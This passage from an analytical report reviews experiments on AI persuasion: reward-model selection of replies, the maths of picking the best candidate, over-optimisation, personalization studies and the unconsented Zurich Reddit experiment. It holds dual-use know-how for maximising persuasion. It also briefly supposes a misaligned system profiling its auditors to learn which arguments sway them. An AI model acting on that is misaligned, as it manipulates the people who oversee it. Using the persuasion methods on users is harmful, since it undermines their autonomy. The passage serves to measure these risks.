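Hackenburg and colleagues built theirs from 56,283 conversations in their first study, as follows:

1. They cut each conversation into partial ones: the first turn, the first two turns, and so on.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how far the participant's opinion would have moved by the end.
3. They added three side tasks: predicting whether the participant gave the latest message a thumbs up, what the participant would write next, and how they would rate the conversation (for example, on enjoyment and strength of argument).
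4. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn in the second study and 20 in the third. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the winner.

Conversations average seven turns, so the first step produces about 394,000 partial conversations. These contain much less information than 394,000 separate conversations would, because all the pieces of one conversation share the same final opinion. The side tasks were meant to prevent overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training data that don't hold for new conversations. Two of them also provide information about individual messages, since the thumbs up and the participant's next reply vary from turn to turn.

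The advantage of predicting the final opinion rather than an immediate reaction is that a question that prepares for an argument three turns later can still get a high score. But the prediction reflects how conversations continued in the first study, where nobody selected the later replies.

A reward model can also predict opinion change well and still be bad at choosing replies. Much of the change depends on the issue and the person, including how far the person's opinion can still move. Accounting for these factors improves the predictions but doesn't help the model rank the 12 candidate replies, because they are all for the same person at the same point in a conversation.

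### How much selection added

The table shows the effects with and without selection. The team gave the Llama models only simple training in conversation, while the commercial models had much more extensive training from their developers.

| Persuading model | Candidates | Without selection | With selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 5.93 pp | 8.97 pp | +3.04 pp |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 7.64 pp | 9.76 pp | +2.12 pp |
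| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 pp | 8.09 pp | −0.29 pp |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 pp | 8.40 pp | −0.15 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 pp | 11.50 pp | +0.06 pp |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 pp | 8.89 pp | +0.27 pp |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 pp | 9.66 pp | +0.61 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 pp | 11.78 pp | +1.27 pp |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 pp | 12.74 pp | +0.98 pp |

For the two open Llama models together, including the versions with SFT, selection added 2.32 pp (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75) to an effect of 7.3 pp, a relative gain of about 32%. For the commercial models, selection added an average of 0.63 pp (0.21 to 1.05) over both studies to an effect of 9.8 pp, a relative gain of about 6%.

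The small Llama model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 to 9 pp, level with that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. But this relied on a large reward model, a version of GPT-4o that had to evaluate 12 candidate messages at every turn. A group that wanted to be independent of any provider would need an open-weight reward model, and the experiments did not test whether a small one would work.

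The features that the reward model selected for are only partly known. With the Llama models, selection added 1.15 fact-checkable claims per conversation. At the average rate of 0.30 pp per claim, these would explain about 0.35 pp, or 15% of the gain. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned also rose, by 3.3 points out of 100. Selection may have produced claims that were more relevant to the participant, or simply filtered out the weaker model's bad replies.

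### The headline figure of 51%

According to the paper's abstract, post-training raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". This matches the first row of the table:

> 8.97 ÷ 5.93 ≈ 1.51

The 51% is therefore the gain from best-of-k selection with Llama 3.1 8B. Hackenburg and colleagues classify selection as post-training because they had to train the reward model, but the persuading model's parameters stayed the same.

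The percentage is large partly because the small model started from a low effect. A model that started at 9.8 pp would gain only 31% from the same 3.04 pp increase. Chance may also have contributed, since about 1,600 people talked to each version and the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 2 to 4 pp. With SFT, the same model's effect rose from 6.72 to 9.07 pp when the reward model chose its messages, a gain of 35%.

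Applying the 51% increase to a leading model would greatly overstate its persuasiveness. It would raise the commercial models' average from 9.8 pp to 14.8 pp, while the measured gain raises it only to about 10.4 pp.

### The mathematics of picking the best

The gain from selection depends on how much the candidates differ, how well the reward model can tell them apart, and how many there are:

> expected gain ≈ ρ × σ × m(k)

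Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, in percentage points. If σ is zero, all the candidates are equally persuasive, so it doesn't matter which one the software sends. The accuracy ρ is the correlation between scores and true effects among those candidates, from 0 for guesswork to 1 for perfect prediction. The last factor, m(k), is the expected value of the highest of k random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

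The highest of 12 scores is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. Part of that advantage comes from the reward model's errors, and multiplying by ρ removes that part. With σ = 3 pp and ρ = 0.5, the expected gain from choosing among 12 candidates is 0.5 × 3 × 1.63 ≈ 2.4 pp.

Working backwards from the measured gains gives the product ρσ:

> open models, 12 candidates: 2.32 ÷ 1.63 ≈ 1.4 pp
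>
> commercial models in the third study, 20 candidates: 0.80 ÷ 1.87 ≈ 0.4 pp

With these two values, the formula predicts the following gains for other numbers of candidates:

| Candidates (k) | m(k) | Gain, open models | Gain, commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 pp | 0.2 pp |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.5 pp | 0.4 pp |
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.3 pp | 0.7 pp |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.7 pp | 0.8 pp |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.6 pp | 1.1 pp |
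| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.6 pp | 1.4 pp |

Returns from adding candidates diminish quickly, with twelve giving half the gain of a thousand. Improving the reward model doesn't have diminishing returns, because doubling ρ doubles the gain at any k.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from the paper. They treat a whole conversation as one draw, although the software chose a reply about seven times per conversation. If each choice had contributed equally, the open models would have gained about 0.33 pp per reply, and ρσ for a single reply would be 0.2 pp. But the choices affect one another, because a good early reply changes what the participant writes next.

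### Why commercial models gained less

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from (a smaller σ in the formula). This is plausible, since a developer's training removes many of the poor answers that a less polished model sometimes gives. To examine this explanation, the team compared how widely the reward model's scores varied between candidate replies for each persuading model.

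A narrow spread of scores doesn't show that the replies were equally good, though, because a reward model that can't distinguish good replies from bad ones will also give them similar scores. If its predictions are right on average, so that replies with a predicted effect of 10 pp produce an average effect of 10 pp, the standard deviation of the scores equals ρσ, which is small when either ρ or σ is small.

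The results give little support to the idea that the reward model was less accurate because it was scoring messages from unfamiliar models. It was trained on data from the first study, which had no examples from GPT-4.5, Grok-3 or the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. If unfamiliarity were the problem, selection should have helped these three models less than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had supplied most of the training conversations. In the third study it helped all three more, although the differences between models are uncertain because each gain has a margin of about 0.8 pp.

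Another explanation that doesn't fit well is that people have little room left to move once a model is already very persuasive. In the third study, the two most persuasive models gained the most. More consistent replies remain the best explanation, but testing this would require measuring σ directly by sending randomly chosen candidates to many people.

The second and third studies' results are compatible, although selection had no visible effect on commercial models in the second (−0.08 pp) and an effect of 0.80 pp in the third. The second study's interval ran from −1.05 to 0.88 pp, which includes both the third study's estimate and the 0.7 pp that the formula predicts for 12 candidates.

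Whether selection would still make newer models more persuasive is unknown. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the 13.9 pp in 2026 using models that followed the information prompt. If these models' replies are even more consistent, an actor might gain very little by choosing among them.

### Selecting within one prompt or across several

Hackenburg and colleagues say their result is probably a lower bound on what a reward model can do. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts, so all the candidates at every turn followed the same strategy. The reward model could pick the best of 12 stories, for example, but it could not replace a story with statistics. This let the team separate the effect of selection from the effect of the prompt, but it also reduced σ.

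How much would selecting across prompts add? The average effects of the eight prompts have a standard deviation of about 1.2 pp. If candidates from a single prompt have a standard deviation of 3 pp, mixing all eight gives

> √(3² + 1.2²) ≈ 3.2 pp

That is only about 8% more variation. A mixture also includes candidates from the weak prompts, so its average before selection is about 2 pp below that of the information prompt alone. Someone who already knows the best prompt may therefore do better by drawing every candidate from it.

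Mixing prompts is more useful if the best strategy depends on the person or the point in the conversation. A reward model might choose a question in the first turn, facts in the next three, and a story for a listener who seems tired of statistics. The averages can't show how often such switches would help. Testers could find out by comparing selection from the information prompt alone with selection from the two or three strongest prompts, using the same number of candidates in each case.

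### When a higher score stops helping

The formula assumes that the reward model is equally accurate for all replies. But it may be least accurate for unusual replies, which a search for the highest score tends to find. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Over-optimisation occurs when selecting more strongly for a high score makes the true result worse.

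Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the problem in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022), using a design that later researchers adopted. Researchers treat one reward model's scores as the true quality of replies and train weaker "proxy" models on its preferences. They then select replies with a proxy and score them with the first model. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), true quality commonly rises at first as the number of candidates grows, then falls.

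Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as k grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it has risen and then started to fall, adding more candidates won't make it rise again.

They demonstrated the problem with 60,000 replies to a single prompt. In one version, the proxy was exactly right for 95% of the replies, but in its top-scoring 5% the order was reversed, so that higher scores meant worse replies. The chance that the highest-scoring candidate comes from this misleading group is 1 − 0.95ᵏ:

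> k = 12: 46%
>
> k = 20: 64%
>
> k = 100: 99%

A proxy that is nearly always right can therefore still mislead on nearly every choice. One remedy is to pick a candidate at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds. In the case with the misleading 5%, once there were around 50 candidates, a tuned version of this method achieved about 10% higher true quality than always picking the top scorer.

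In a second experiment, the proxies learned from between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. Data on persuasion are probably noisier. With the standard deviations from the SFT example (3 points for conversations, 16 for final opinions), the less persuasive of two conversations would appear more persuasive about 44% of the time. Large datasets can average out much of this noise, but a reward model for persuasion could still easily learn false patterns.

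For example, once people have begun to agree with an AI, it often thanks them for keeping an open mind. A reward model might learn that such thanks precede large changes of opinion, and then favour messages containing them even for people who haven't changed their minds at all. This would rarely matter with two candidate messages, but among a thousand, one would probably contain such thanks.

The 2025 experiments show that selecting among 12 candidates can still help, but they don't show how many candidates would give the largest gain, because each study tested only one number. Finding that number would take many participants because the predicted differences are small. Between 20 and 100 candidates, the predicted difference is 0.9 pp for the open models, which would take about 4,800 conversations per group to detect with 80% power. For the commercial models it is 0.27 pp, which would take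 about 55,000.

A cheaper check is to compare the reward model's average predicted effect for the replies it chose with their measured effect. If the gap widens as k grows, this suggests that selection is increasingly favoring replies the reward model has scored wrongly. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that using several reward models together reduces such errors but does not eliminate them.

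Selection can also produce more false claims, even when it increases persuasion. With the Llama models, it lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The reward model had learned to predict opinion change, and its training did not separately reward accuracy. Participants' reactions don't favor accuracy either. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people mostly failed to notice inaccuracy. However, false claims don't seem to explain why selection worked. In the 2025 study, explicitly telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information did not significantly increase persuasion (−0.73 pp, p = 0.157).

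### AI judges in place of human data

Collecting tens of thousands of conversations is expensive, so an actor might instead ask an existing language model which reply is most persuasive. This requires no new data from people, but the model's ρ could be much lower.

According to the formula, a judge that is 80% as accurate as the reward model needs about 30 candidate replies to match what the reward model achieves with 12. A judge that is half as accurate needs more than 1,000, and over-optimisation becomes a serious concern with that many. Since an actor can't easily make up for a poor judge by generating more replies, human data are worth paying for if they improve accuracy substantially.

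An AI judge may also measure the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues trained a small persuader model on conversations with a simulated listener. They rewarded the persuader for making the listener more receptive during the conversation and for the listener's final decision. When they raised the weight on receptiveness from 0.5 to 1, full acceptance in new scenarios fell from 52.5% to 30.0%, although the listener ended up just as receptive. Both measures came from the same simulated listener, so the gap between an AI's judgement and a real person's decision could be larger.

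Training a separate reward model for each outcome doesn't guarantee that every model will work either. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* tested three predictors for conversations about giving to charity. On conversations outside their training data, the predictors for donation amount and changes of mind did better than chance, but the predictor for agreement to donate did not reliably do so.

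However, El and Zou's success with product descriptions suggests that AI judgements can contain some information about people, though it is weak evidence about an AI judge's ρ for political conversations.

Khalaf and colleagues suggest using an AI judge as the "true" measure when deciding how many candidates to generate. That can work if the judge is known to be reliable for the task. For persuasion, it would mean checking the reward model against another uncertain predictor, and both might be wrong in the same way about what changes minds.

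A direct comparison would randomly assign people to conversations with no message selection, selection by an ordinary language model, or selection by a reward model trained on human opinions. The persuading model, prompt and number of candidates would stay the same. As with prompts, detecting a difference of 1 percentage point would take about 4,000 conversations per group. If the ordinary model did nearly as well as the reward model, many more actors could use best-of-k selection, because they would not need a large dataset of persuasive conversations.

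## Giving the model information about the person

Campaigns usually know something about the people they want to persuade, and the company behind a chatbot may know a great deal. Personalization means giving the model this information so it can adapt what it says. The older word for this in politics is microtargeting, which became notorious when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target ads during the 2016 US presidential election.

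Researchers have tested six kinds of data:

- *Stated opinions and reasons:* how far someone agrees with a position, and why, in their own words.
- *Demographics and politics:* age, education, party and so on.
- *Personality:* usually questionnaire scores for traits such as extraversion.
- *Posting history:* what someone has written online, from which a model can guess their other characteristics.
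- *Memory of past chats* with the same person.
- *Bodily signals:* heart rate or the size of the pupils, for example.

### The largest test

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues chose at random which conversations would use personal data. They tried three methods:

1. *Prompting.* In the first study, they added the participant's opinion score and written reasons to the model's instructions.
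2. *Fine-tuning.* In the second, about half of the training conversations for SFT came with personal data. Besides the opinion and reasons, these covered age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and the importance of the issue.
3. *Reward modelling.* In the second and third, the reward model that picked the replies received the same data in about half of the conversations.

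Across all methods and studies, personal data added 0.43 pp (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 pp, a relative gain of about 5%. Telling the model to use facts added more than five times as much. The table shows the separate estimates. "Developer-trained" models had their makers' full training, while the others had only simple training in conversation.

| Study | Models | Persuasion method | Gain from personal data (95% interval) |
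|---|---|---|---|
| First, round 1 | Simply trained | None | +0.06 pp (−0.54 to 0.66) |
| First, round 1 | Developer-trained | None | −0.06 pp (−0.77 to 0.65) |
| First, round 2 | GPT-4o | None | +0.62 pp (0.23 to 1.01) |
| Second | Simply trained | None | +0.25 pp (−0.43 to 0.93) |
| Second | Simply trained | SFT | +0.02 pp (−0.81 to 0.85) |
| Second | Simply trained | Reward model | +0.89 pp (0.02 to 1.77) |
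| Second | Simply trained | SFT and reward model | +0.94 pp (0.06 to 1.81) |
| Second | Developer-trained | None | −0.20 pp (−1.55 to 1.16) |
| Second | Developer-trained | Reward model | +0.78 pp (−0.60 to 2.17) |
| Third | Developer-trained | None | +0.77 pp (0.12 to 1.42) |
| Third | Developer-trained | Reward model | +0.35 pp (−0.32 to 1.01) |

No estimate exceeds 1 pp, although several intervals extend above that. In the second study, personal data seemed to help most when a reward model used them, but the third study's results suggest the opposite. The eleven estimates vary about as much as they would by chance if the true gain were the same everywhere. Cochran's Q, which measures this variation, is about 10, which is its expected value in that case. There is therefore no good evidence that any one of these methods works better than the others.

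### The GPT-4 debates

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger figure. In the study, 900 participants debated a social or political question online for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents, both human and AI, could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table gives the change in the odds of ending closer to the opponent's side, compared with debating a person who couldn't see these details.

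| Opponent | Change in odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Person with data | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) |
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) |

Writers often quote the 81.2% as the benefit of personalization. Dalmiere and colleagues do so in explaining why they personalized every model-written text in their own experiment. But the figure combines two changes, replacing a person with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the data:

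> 1.219 × 1.487 ≈ 1.81

Only the second factor, a gain of 48.7%, measures the effect of personalization. The original article reported this gain as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (September 2026) fixed a calculation error and revised the p-value to 0.07. The interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the personal data may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds.

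The version of GPT-4 without data was also a weak opponent. The researchers limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which left little room for the facts that make AI persuasive in longer conversations. Participants also had to defend a randomly assigned side, and their opinions tended to shift further towards that side in every condition except GPT-4 with data. The effect of personal data may therefore not be the same in an ordinary conversation.

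### Tailored compared with what?

Whether personalization seems to help or hurt can even depend on the comparison chosen. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four political issues for 8,587 Americans. Some messages drew on up to nine true facts about the reader, some drew on false ones, and some were generic.

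| Message | Effect compared with no message |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.20 pp |
| Tailored to the reader's true profile | 4.83 pp |
| Tailored to a false profile | 3.12 pp |

If the study had included only the two tailored versions, messages based on a true profile would have looked 1.7 pp better than those based on a false one. But they did 1.4 pp worse than the generic message. Neither difference is statistically significant, though the generic message did significantly better than the one based on a false profile. This is probably because a generic message can use the arguments with the widest appeal, while a tailored one may drop some of them to make room for arguments aimed at a supposed type of person. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may also have oversimplified or misrepresented what particular groups believe.

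The best-known earlier evidence for personalization came mostly from comparing matching messages with mismatching ones. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people. In the first, GPT-3 wrote iPhone adverts for people with different personality traits, including one for "extraverted and enthusiastic" people and another for "reserved and quiet" people. More extraverted participants tended to prefer the extraverted advert. This shows that the model can write for a personality type, but a good generic advert might have worked better than either. Only the fourth study compared personalized adverts with generic ones, for a trip to Rome and a pair of trainers. Matz and colleagues conclude from the four studies that personalized messages have significantly more influence.

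*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared adverts by an AI with adverts by human experts, all tailored to the reader's personality. The 400 participants chose the AI's adverts 51.1% of the time. Because both kinds were tailored, this comparison doesn't measure whether tailoring helped. In a second experiment with 800 people, which used general techniques such as appeals to authority, the AI's share rose to 59.1%.

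*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) made the comparisons needed to test personalization in charitable giving. Each participant saw six short appeals from cancer charities, written by GPT-4.5 or by people, and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. The appeals were generic, matched to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or matched to an opposite profile. In the first experiment, with 658 people, appeals matched to an opposite profile did worse. In the second, with 642, personalized appeals did better. Together, the results suggest that fitting an appeal to its reader has some benefit, but not a dependable one. The sums were also tiny, and showing all six appeals on one page may have exaggerated the differences between them.

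### Ratings, purchases and opinions

Many of the positive results concern what people think of a message, which is easier to change than what they think of its subject. Matz and colleagues measured both ratings and willingness to pay. When participants saw several iPhone adverts in turn, those one standard deviation more extraverted would pay about $33 more for the phone in the advert aimed at extraverts. In a stricter test, 320 people saw only one version each. They still rated matching messages as more effective, but the effects on willingness to pay for a phone or donate to a politician were small and not statistically significant.

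In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky used a language model to estimate how well each of ten real political adverts from Facebook would suit people who are open to new experiences. Participants in two samples, of 440 and 804 people, rated an advert as more persuasive when it matched their own openness. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that pop-up warnings did not remove this advantage. A law requiring labels might therefore fail to remove whatever advantage tailoring gives.

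Studies that measured political opinions have found less benefit from personalizing messages. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written messages moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, but found no evidence that microtargeted messages were more persuasive than a single generic one.

### Memory and bodily signals

Unlike a questionnaire, a chatbot that people use every day could keep learning about them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

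How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. Personalization affected how people sought advice and shared information. This could matter for persuasion, since a persuader can use what people disclose, but the experiment did not test whether the chatbot could change people's opinions on a chosen issue.

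*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of giving a model people's physiological data, at first without their knowledge. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets and had four spoken conversations each with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received readings of their heart rate and pupil size. Participants learned of this only after the second conversation. While the sensing was secret, it raised ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by 1.42 points on a seven-point scale. Over all four conversations, it was associated with an extra 0.57-point shift of opinion towards the chatbot's side (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07).

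A shift of 0.57 points is 9.5% of the distance from 1 to 7. That would be larger than the effect of an average conversation without personal data in the 2025 experiments. It is hard to believe that two noisy physiological measures could make so much difference. The sample was so small that the interval extends from about 1% to 18% of the scale.

Along with the readings, the model also received instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, which it did not receive in the other conversations. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% otherwise. The instructions may simply have made the chatbot more assertive. Testers could check this by keeping the instructions but giving the model another person's readings. If it persuaded just as well, the participant's own readings would not have made it more persuasive.

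### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

The best-known attempt to use people's posting history was made without their consent. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. For some replies, the researchers used one model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and another to write an argument using these guesses.

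The forum's users and moderators did not know about the experiment, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts claimed false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, so the results never went through peer review.

According to a draft that circulated at the time, about 18% of the personalized comments earned a delta, compared with about 17% of generic AI comments and 3% of human ones. These figures deserve little weight in an estimate of what AI can do, but they suggest that personal data contributed almost nothing to the AI's advantage over people, because the one-percentage-point gap between personalized and generic comments could easily be chance.

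### What a conversation already reveals

A chatbot without a profile still gets information about the person as they talk. Someone who opposes new housing because of traffic will probably mention traffic, and the model can respond to it. In the first of the 2025 studies, the personalized model received the participant's reasons before the conversation, but the generic model could get many of the same reasons within a turn or two. The 0.43 pp therefore measures what the data added beyond what the model could learn from the conversation itself.

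This suggests that personal data should help more with single messages, where the model has no chance to learn from the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts did not find such gains from demographics, and neither did Argyle and colleagues. People's reasons for their views may be more useful. In *Just the Facts*, a message that answered those reasons had most of the effect of a full dialogue. But the study did not compare it with a generic message of the same kind, so the value of knowing the reasons remains uncertain.

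### When targeting can pay

Targeting can only help if different messages work on different people. To see why, split the effect of message *j* on person *i* into three parts:

> effect = persuadability of person i + average quality of message j + fit between i and j

Persuadability is how easily a person changes their mind, whatever the message. Even large differences in persuadability give no reason to send different people different messages. Fit is how much better or worse a message works on a person than the other two parts would predict. If fit were always zero, the message with the highest average quality would be best for everyone, and a persuader wouldn't need personal data.

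Suppose a persuader has eight equally good messages, and fit varies with a standard deviation of 1 pp. If the persuader uses personal data to pick the message with the highest predicted fit, the formula for choosing among candidate replies applies again. For eight messages m(k) is 1.42, so with a prediction accuracy of 0.3

> gain from targeting ≈ 1.42 × 1 pp × 0.3 ≈ 0.43 pp

The estimate equals the gain in the 2025 experiments, but that doesn't show that the true spread is 1 pp or the true accuracy 0.3, because a spread of 2 pp and an accuracy of 0.15 would give the same estimate.

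Hackenburg and colleagues read their small effect as support for theories in which people respond to messages in broadly similar ways. Much research on political messages supports this view. But the gain from targeting depends on how much people's responses differ, multiplied by how accurately the model predicts those differences. A small gain could therefore also mean that people differ a lot and the models predicted those differences badly. In that case, better data or better models could still make targeting much more effective. Some evidence suggests that the amount of variation depends on the issue. Hackenburg and Margetts describe an earlier study by Tappin and colleagues in which microtargeting had a clear advantage on some issues and not on others.

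Targeting helps less when one message is better on average than the rest. Among the eight strategies in the 2025 experiments, the information prompt beat the second-best prompt by 0.9 pp. With a spread of 1 pp and an accuracy of 0.3, the predicted difference in fit between two strategies has a standard deviation of about 0.42 pp. That difference would outweigh a 0.9 pp disadvantage for fewer than 2% of people, and switching them to the other strategy would raise the average effect across everyone by less than 0.01 pp. A persuader who already has a strong generic prompt would do better to use personal data to choose which facts to present than to choose a strategy.

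### What richer data could add

The table extends the example with eight messages to other values.

| Spread of fit | Accuracy 0.3 | Accuracy 0.6 | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pp | 0.4 pp | 0.9 pp | 1.4 pp |
| 2 pp | 0.9 pp | 1.7 pp | 2.8 pp |
| 3 pp | 1.3 pp | 2.6 pp | 4.3 pp |

Better data could raise the accuracy of the predictions, but if people differ by only 1 pp in what works on them, even perfect predictions add 1.4 pp. Larger gains need a larger spread, which intimate knowledge might create by making new messages possible. For example, an argument about hospital funding that mentions the ward where someone's mother was treated might be very effective for that person but pointless for anyone else. With a spread of 3 pp and an accuracy of 0.6, targeting would add 2.6 pp, slightly more than the information prompt's advantage over a plain instruction.

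Adding more facts about a person has not reliably helped so far. In the study by Hackenburg and Margetts, each additional fact increased the effect by 0.13 percentage points (p = 0.20). The implied interval is about −0.07 to 0.33 points, so going from one fact to nine could have reduced the effect by about half a point or increased it by more than two and a half. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a full personality profile, it dealt with the traits one after another instead of combining them, so they used only each person's most distinctive trait. Current models are probably much better at combining information, but the experiments with newer models did not vary the amount of data in this way.

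*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a simulation study, found stronger effects when a model had information about a user's characteristics, such as religious beliefs, than when it had only their previous answer. It proposes that broader profiles cause more opinion change, as a hypothesis for later research.

### What remains untested

None of these experiments used the kind of record a chatbot could build over months of conversations about someone's health, money and family. The closest experiment gave people relationship advice for five days, but it didn't measure opinion change. A misaligned system that worked with the same few auditors every day could gather a similar record about each of them, including which arguments had convinced them before. Experiments with strangers provide little evidence of how useful such a record would be.

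The effect on vulnerable people is also unknown. The average gain of 0.43 pp is consistent with a gain of 10 pp among about 4% of people and none among the rest. Hackenburg and Margetts compared groups of readers and found that targeted messages persuaded people aged 46 and over more than younger people, with no significant differences by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion. Comparing such broad groups would not reveal an effect on people who are lonely, bereaved or in debt. Researchers can't ethically test for one by directing a manipulative chatbot at people in a crisis, so this part of the ceiling may stay uncertain.

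Finally, a real persuader can also use personal data to decide whom to approach. The experiments assigned people to conversations at random, so they tested only the choice of what to say. In the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 5.8 pp larger among people who initially disagreed than among all participants. An actor with a limited number of conversations would therefore gain more than 13 times as much per conversation from talking only to people who disagree as from personalizing the arguments. But the best audience depends on the goal. In the petition experiments, most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed, and a campaign in a close referendum might prefer voters near the middle, because a shift of a few points could move them to the other side.

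## Combining the methods and estimating the maximum

A determined persuader would combine a good prompt, a reward model and personal data with the most persuasive model available. To estimate what that achieves, testers have to find the best of many combinations and then measure its effect. If they use the same data for both steps, the estimate will be too high.

### Why the best-looking combination misleads

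The third of the 2025 studies crossed four models with eight prompts, with and without the reward model, and with and without personal data:

> 4 × 8 × 2 × 2 = 128 combinations

Hackenburg and colleagues collected 17,834 persuasive conversations in that study, or about 139 per combination. Final opinions had a standard deviation of 16 points, so the average for a single combination has a standard error of 16 ÷ √139 ≈ 1.36 pp.

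Suppose that all 128 combinations were equally persuasive. Their averages would still differ by chance, and the highest of 128 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking combination would therefore appear to beat the average by

> 2.6 × 1.36 ≈ 3.5 pp

although it was no better than any other. The average effect in the third study was about 10.6 pp, so a tester who simply reported the winner would announce about 14 pp, and an elicitation gap of a third that didn't exist.

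Unequal group sizes make the problem worse. Grok-3 had about 62 conversations per combination, while the other models had about 165. Even if all combinations were equally persuasive, the one with the highest estimate would exceed the average by more than 4 pp, and it would usually involve Grok-3, because small groups produce more extreme averages.

Real differences between combinations reduce the exaggeration, since a strong combination needs less luck to come first. If the true effects have a standard deviation of τ and the sampling error is s, then

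> luck in the winner's result ≈ 2.6 × s² ÷ √(τ² + s²)

The differences between models and prompts in the third study suggest a τ of about 2.4 pp. With s = 1.36 pp, the best-looking combination would show an effect of about 17.7 pp, of which about 16.0 pp would be its true effect and about 1.7 pp would be luck.

The same problem arises with human persuaders. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the 132 ordinary survey workers held about eight persuasive conversations each. With a 16-point spread in final opinions, the best record among 132 equally able people would, by chance, be about 14 pp above their average of 4.7 pp, and so well above the AI's 13.9 pp. The team therefore used a statistical model that pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, more strongly when it is based on fewer conversations. After this correction, the highest of the 318 estimates for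 individual persuaders was 9.9 pp. Without it, three of the 318 were significantly above the AI, but chance alone would produce about 16 such results if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

### Choosing with some people and measuring with others

A simple remedy is to choose the winner using half of the participants and measure its effect on the other half. But each combination would then have only about 70 people for each step, and a standard error of 1.9 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues used *cross-fitting* in 2025, which lets every participant help with both steps without ever influencing their own selection:

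1. Divide the conversations into parts, for example five.
2. Train a prediction model on four of the parts. It predicts opinion change from the study, the AI model, its training, the prompt and the use of personal data.
3. Apply it to the fifth part, which it has not seen. These are called out-of-fold predictions.
4. Repeat until every part has predictions.
5. Take the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, and compare those participants' actual final opinions with the control group's.

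The prediction model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts conversations into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the AI was GPT-4.5 or whether it had the information prompt. For each conversation, it predicts the average opinion change among the training conversations in the same group. Because the trees are trained on different random samples of the data, their errors partly cancel out.

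A participant who happened to move 60 points could not get into the 500 for that reason, because the forest that scored their conversation was not trained on their answer. Chance results could still lead the forest to favour a mediocre combination, but that combination's effect would then be estimated from people whose answers had not contributed to those results, so a bad choice would tend to lower the final estimate. The forest also could not pick out easily persuaded people, since it used only the features of the experiment and not the participant's characteristics or first opinion.

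The forest also pools information across combinations. About 2,200 people in the third study talked with a model that had the information prompt, so the forest could estimate that prompt's value from all of them. A tester who treated the 128 combinations separately would have only about 139 people per combination.

### What the best combinations achieved

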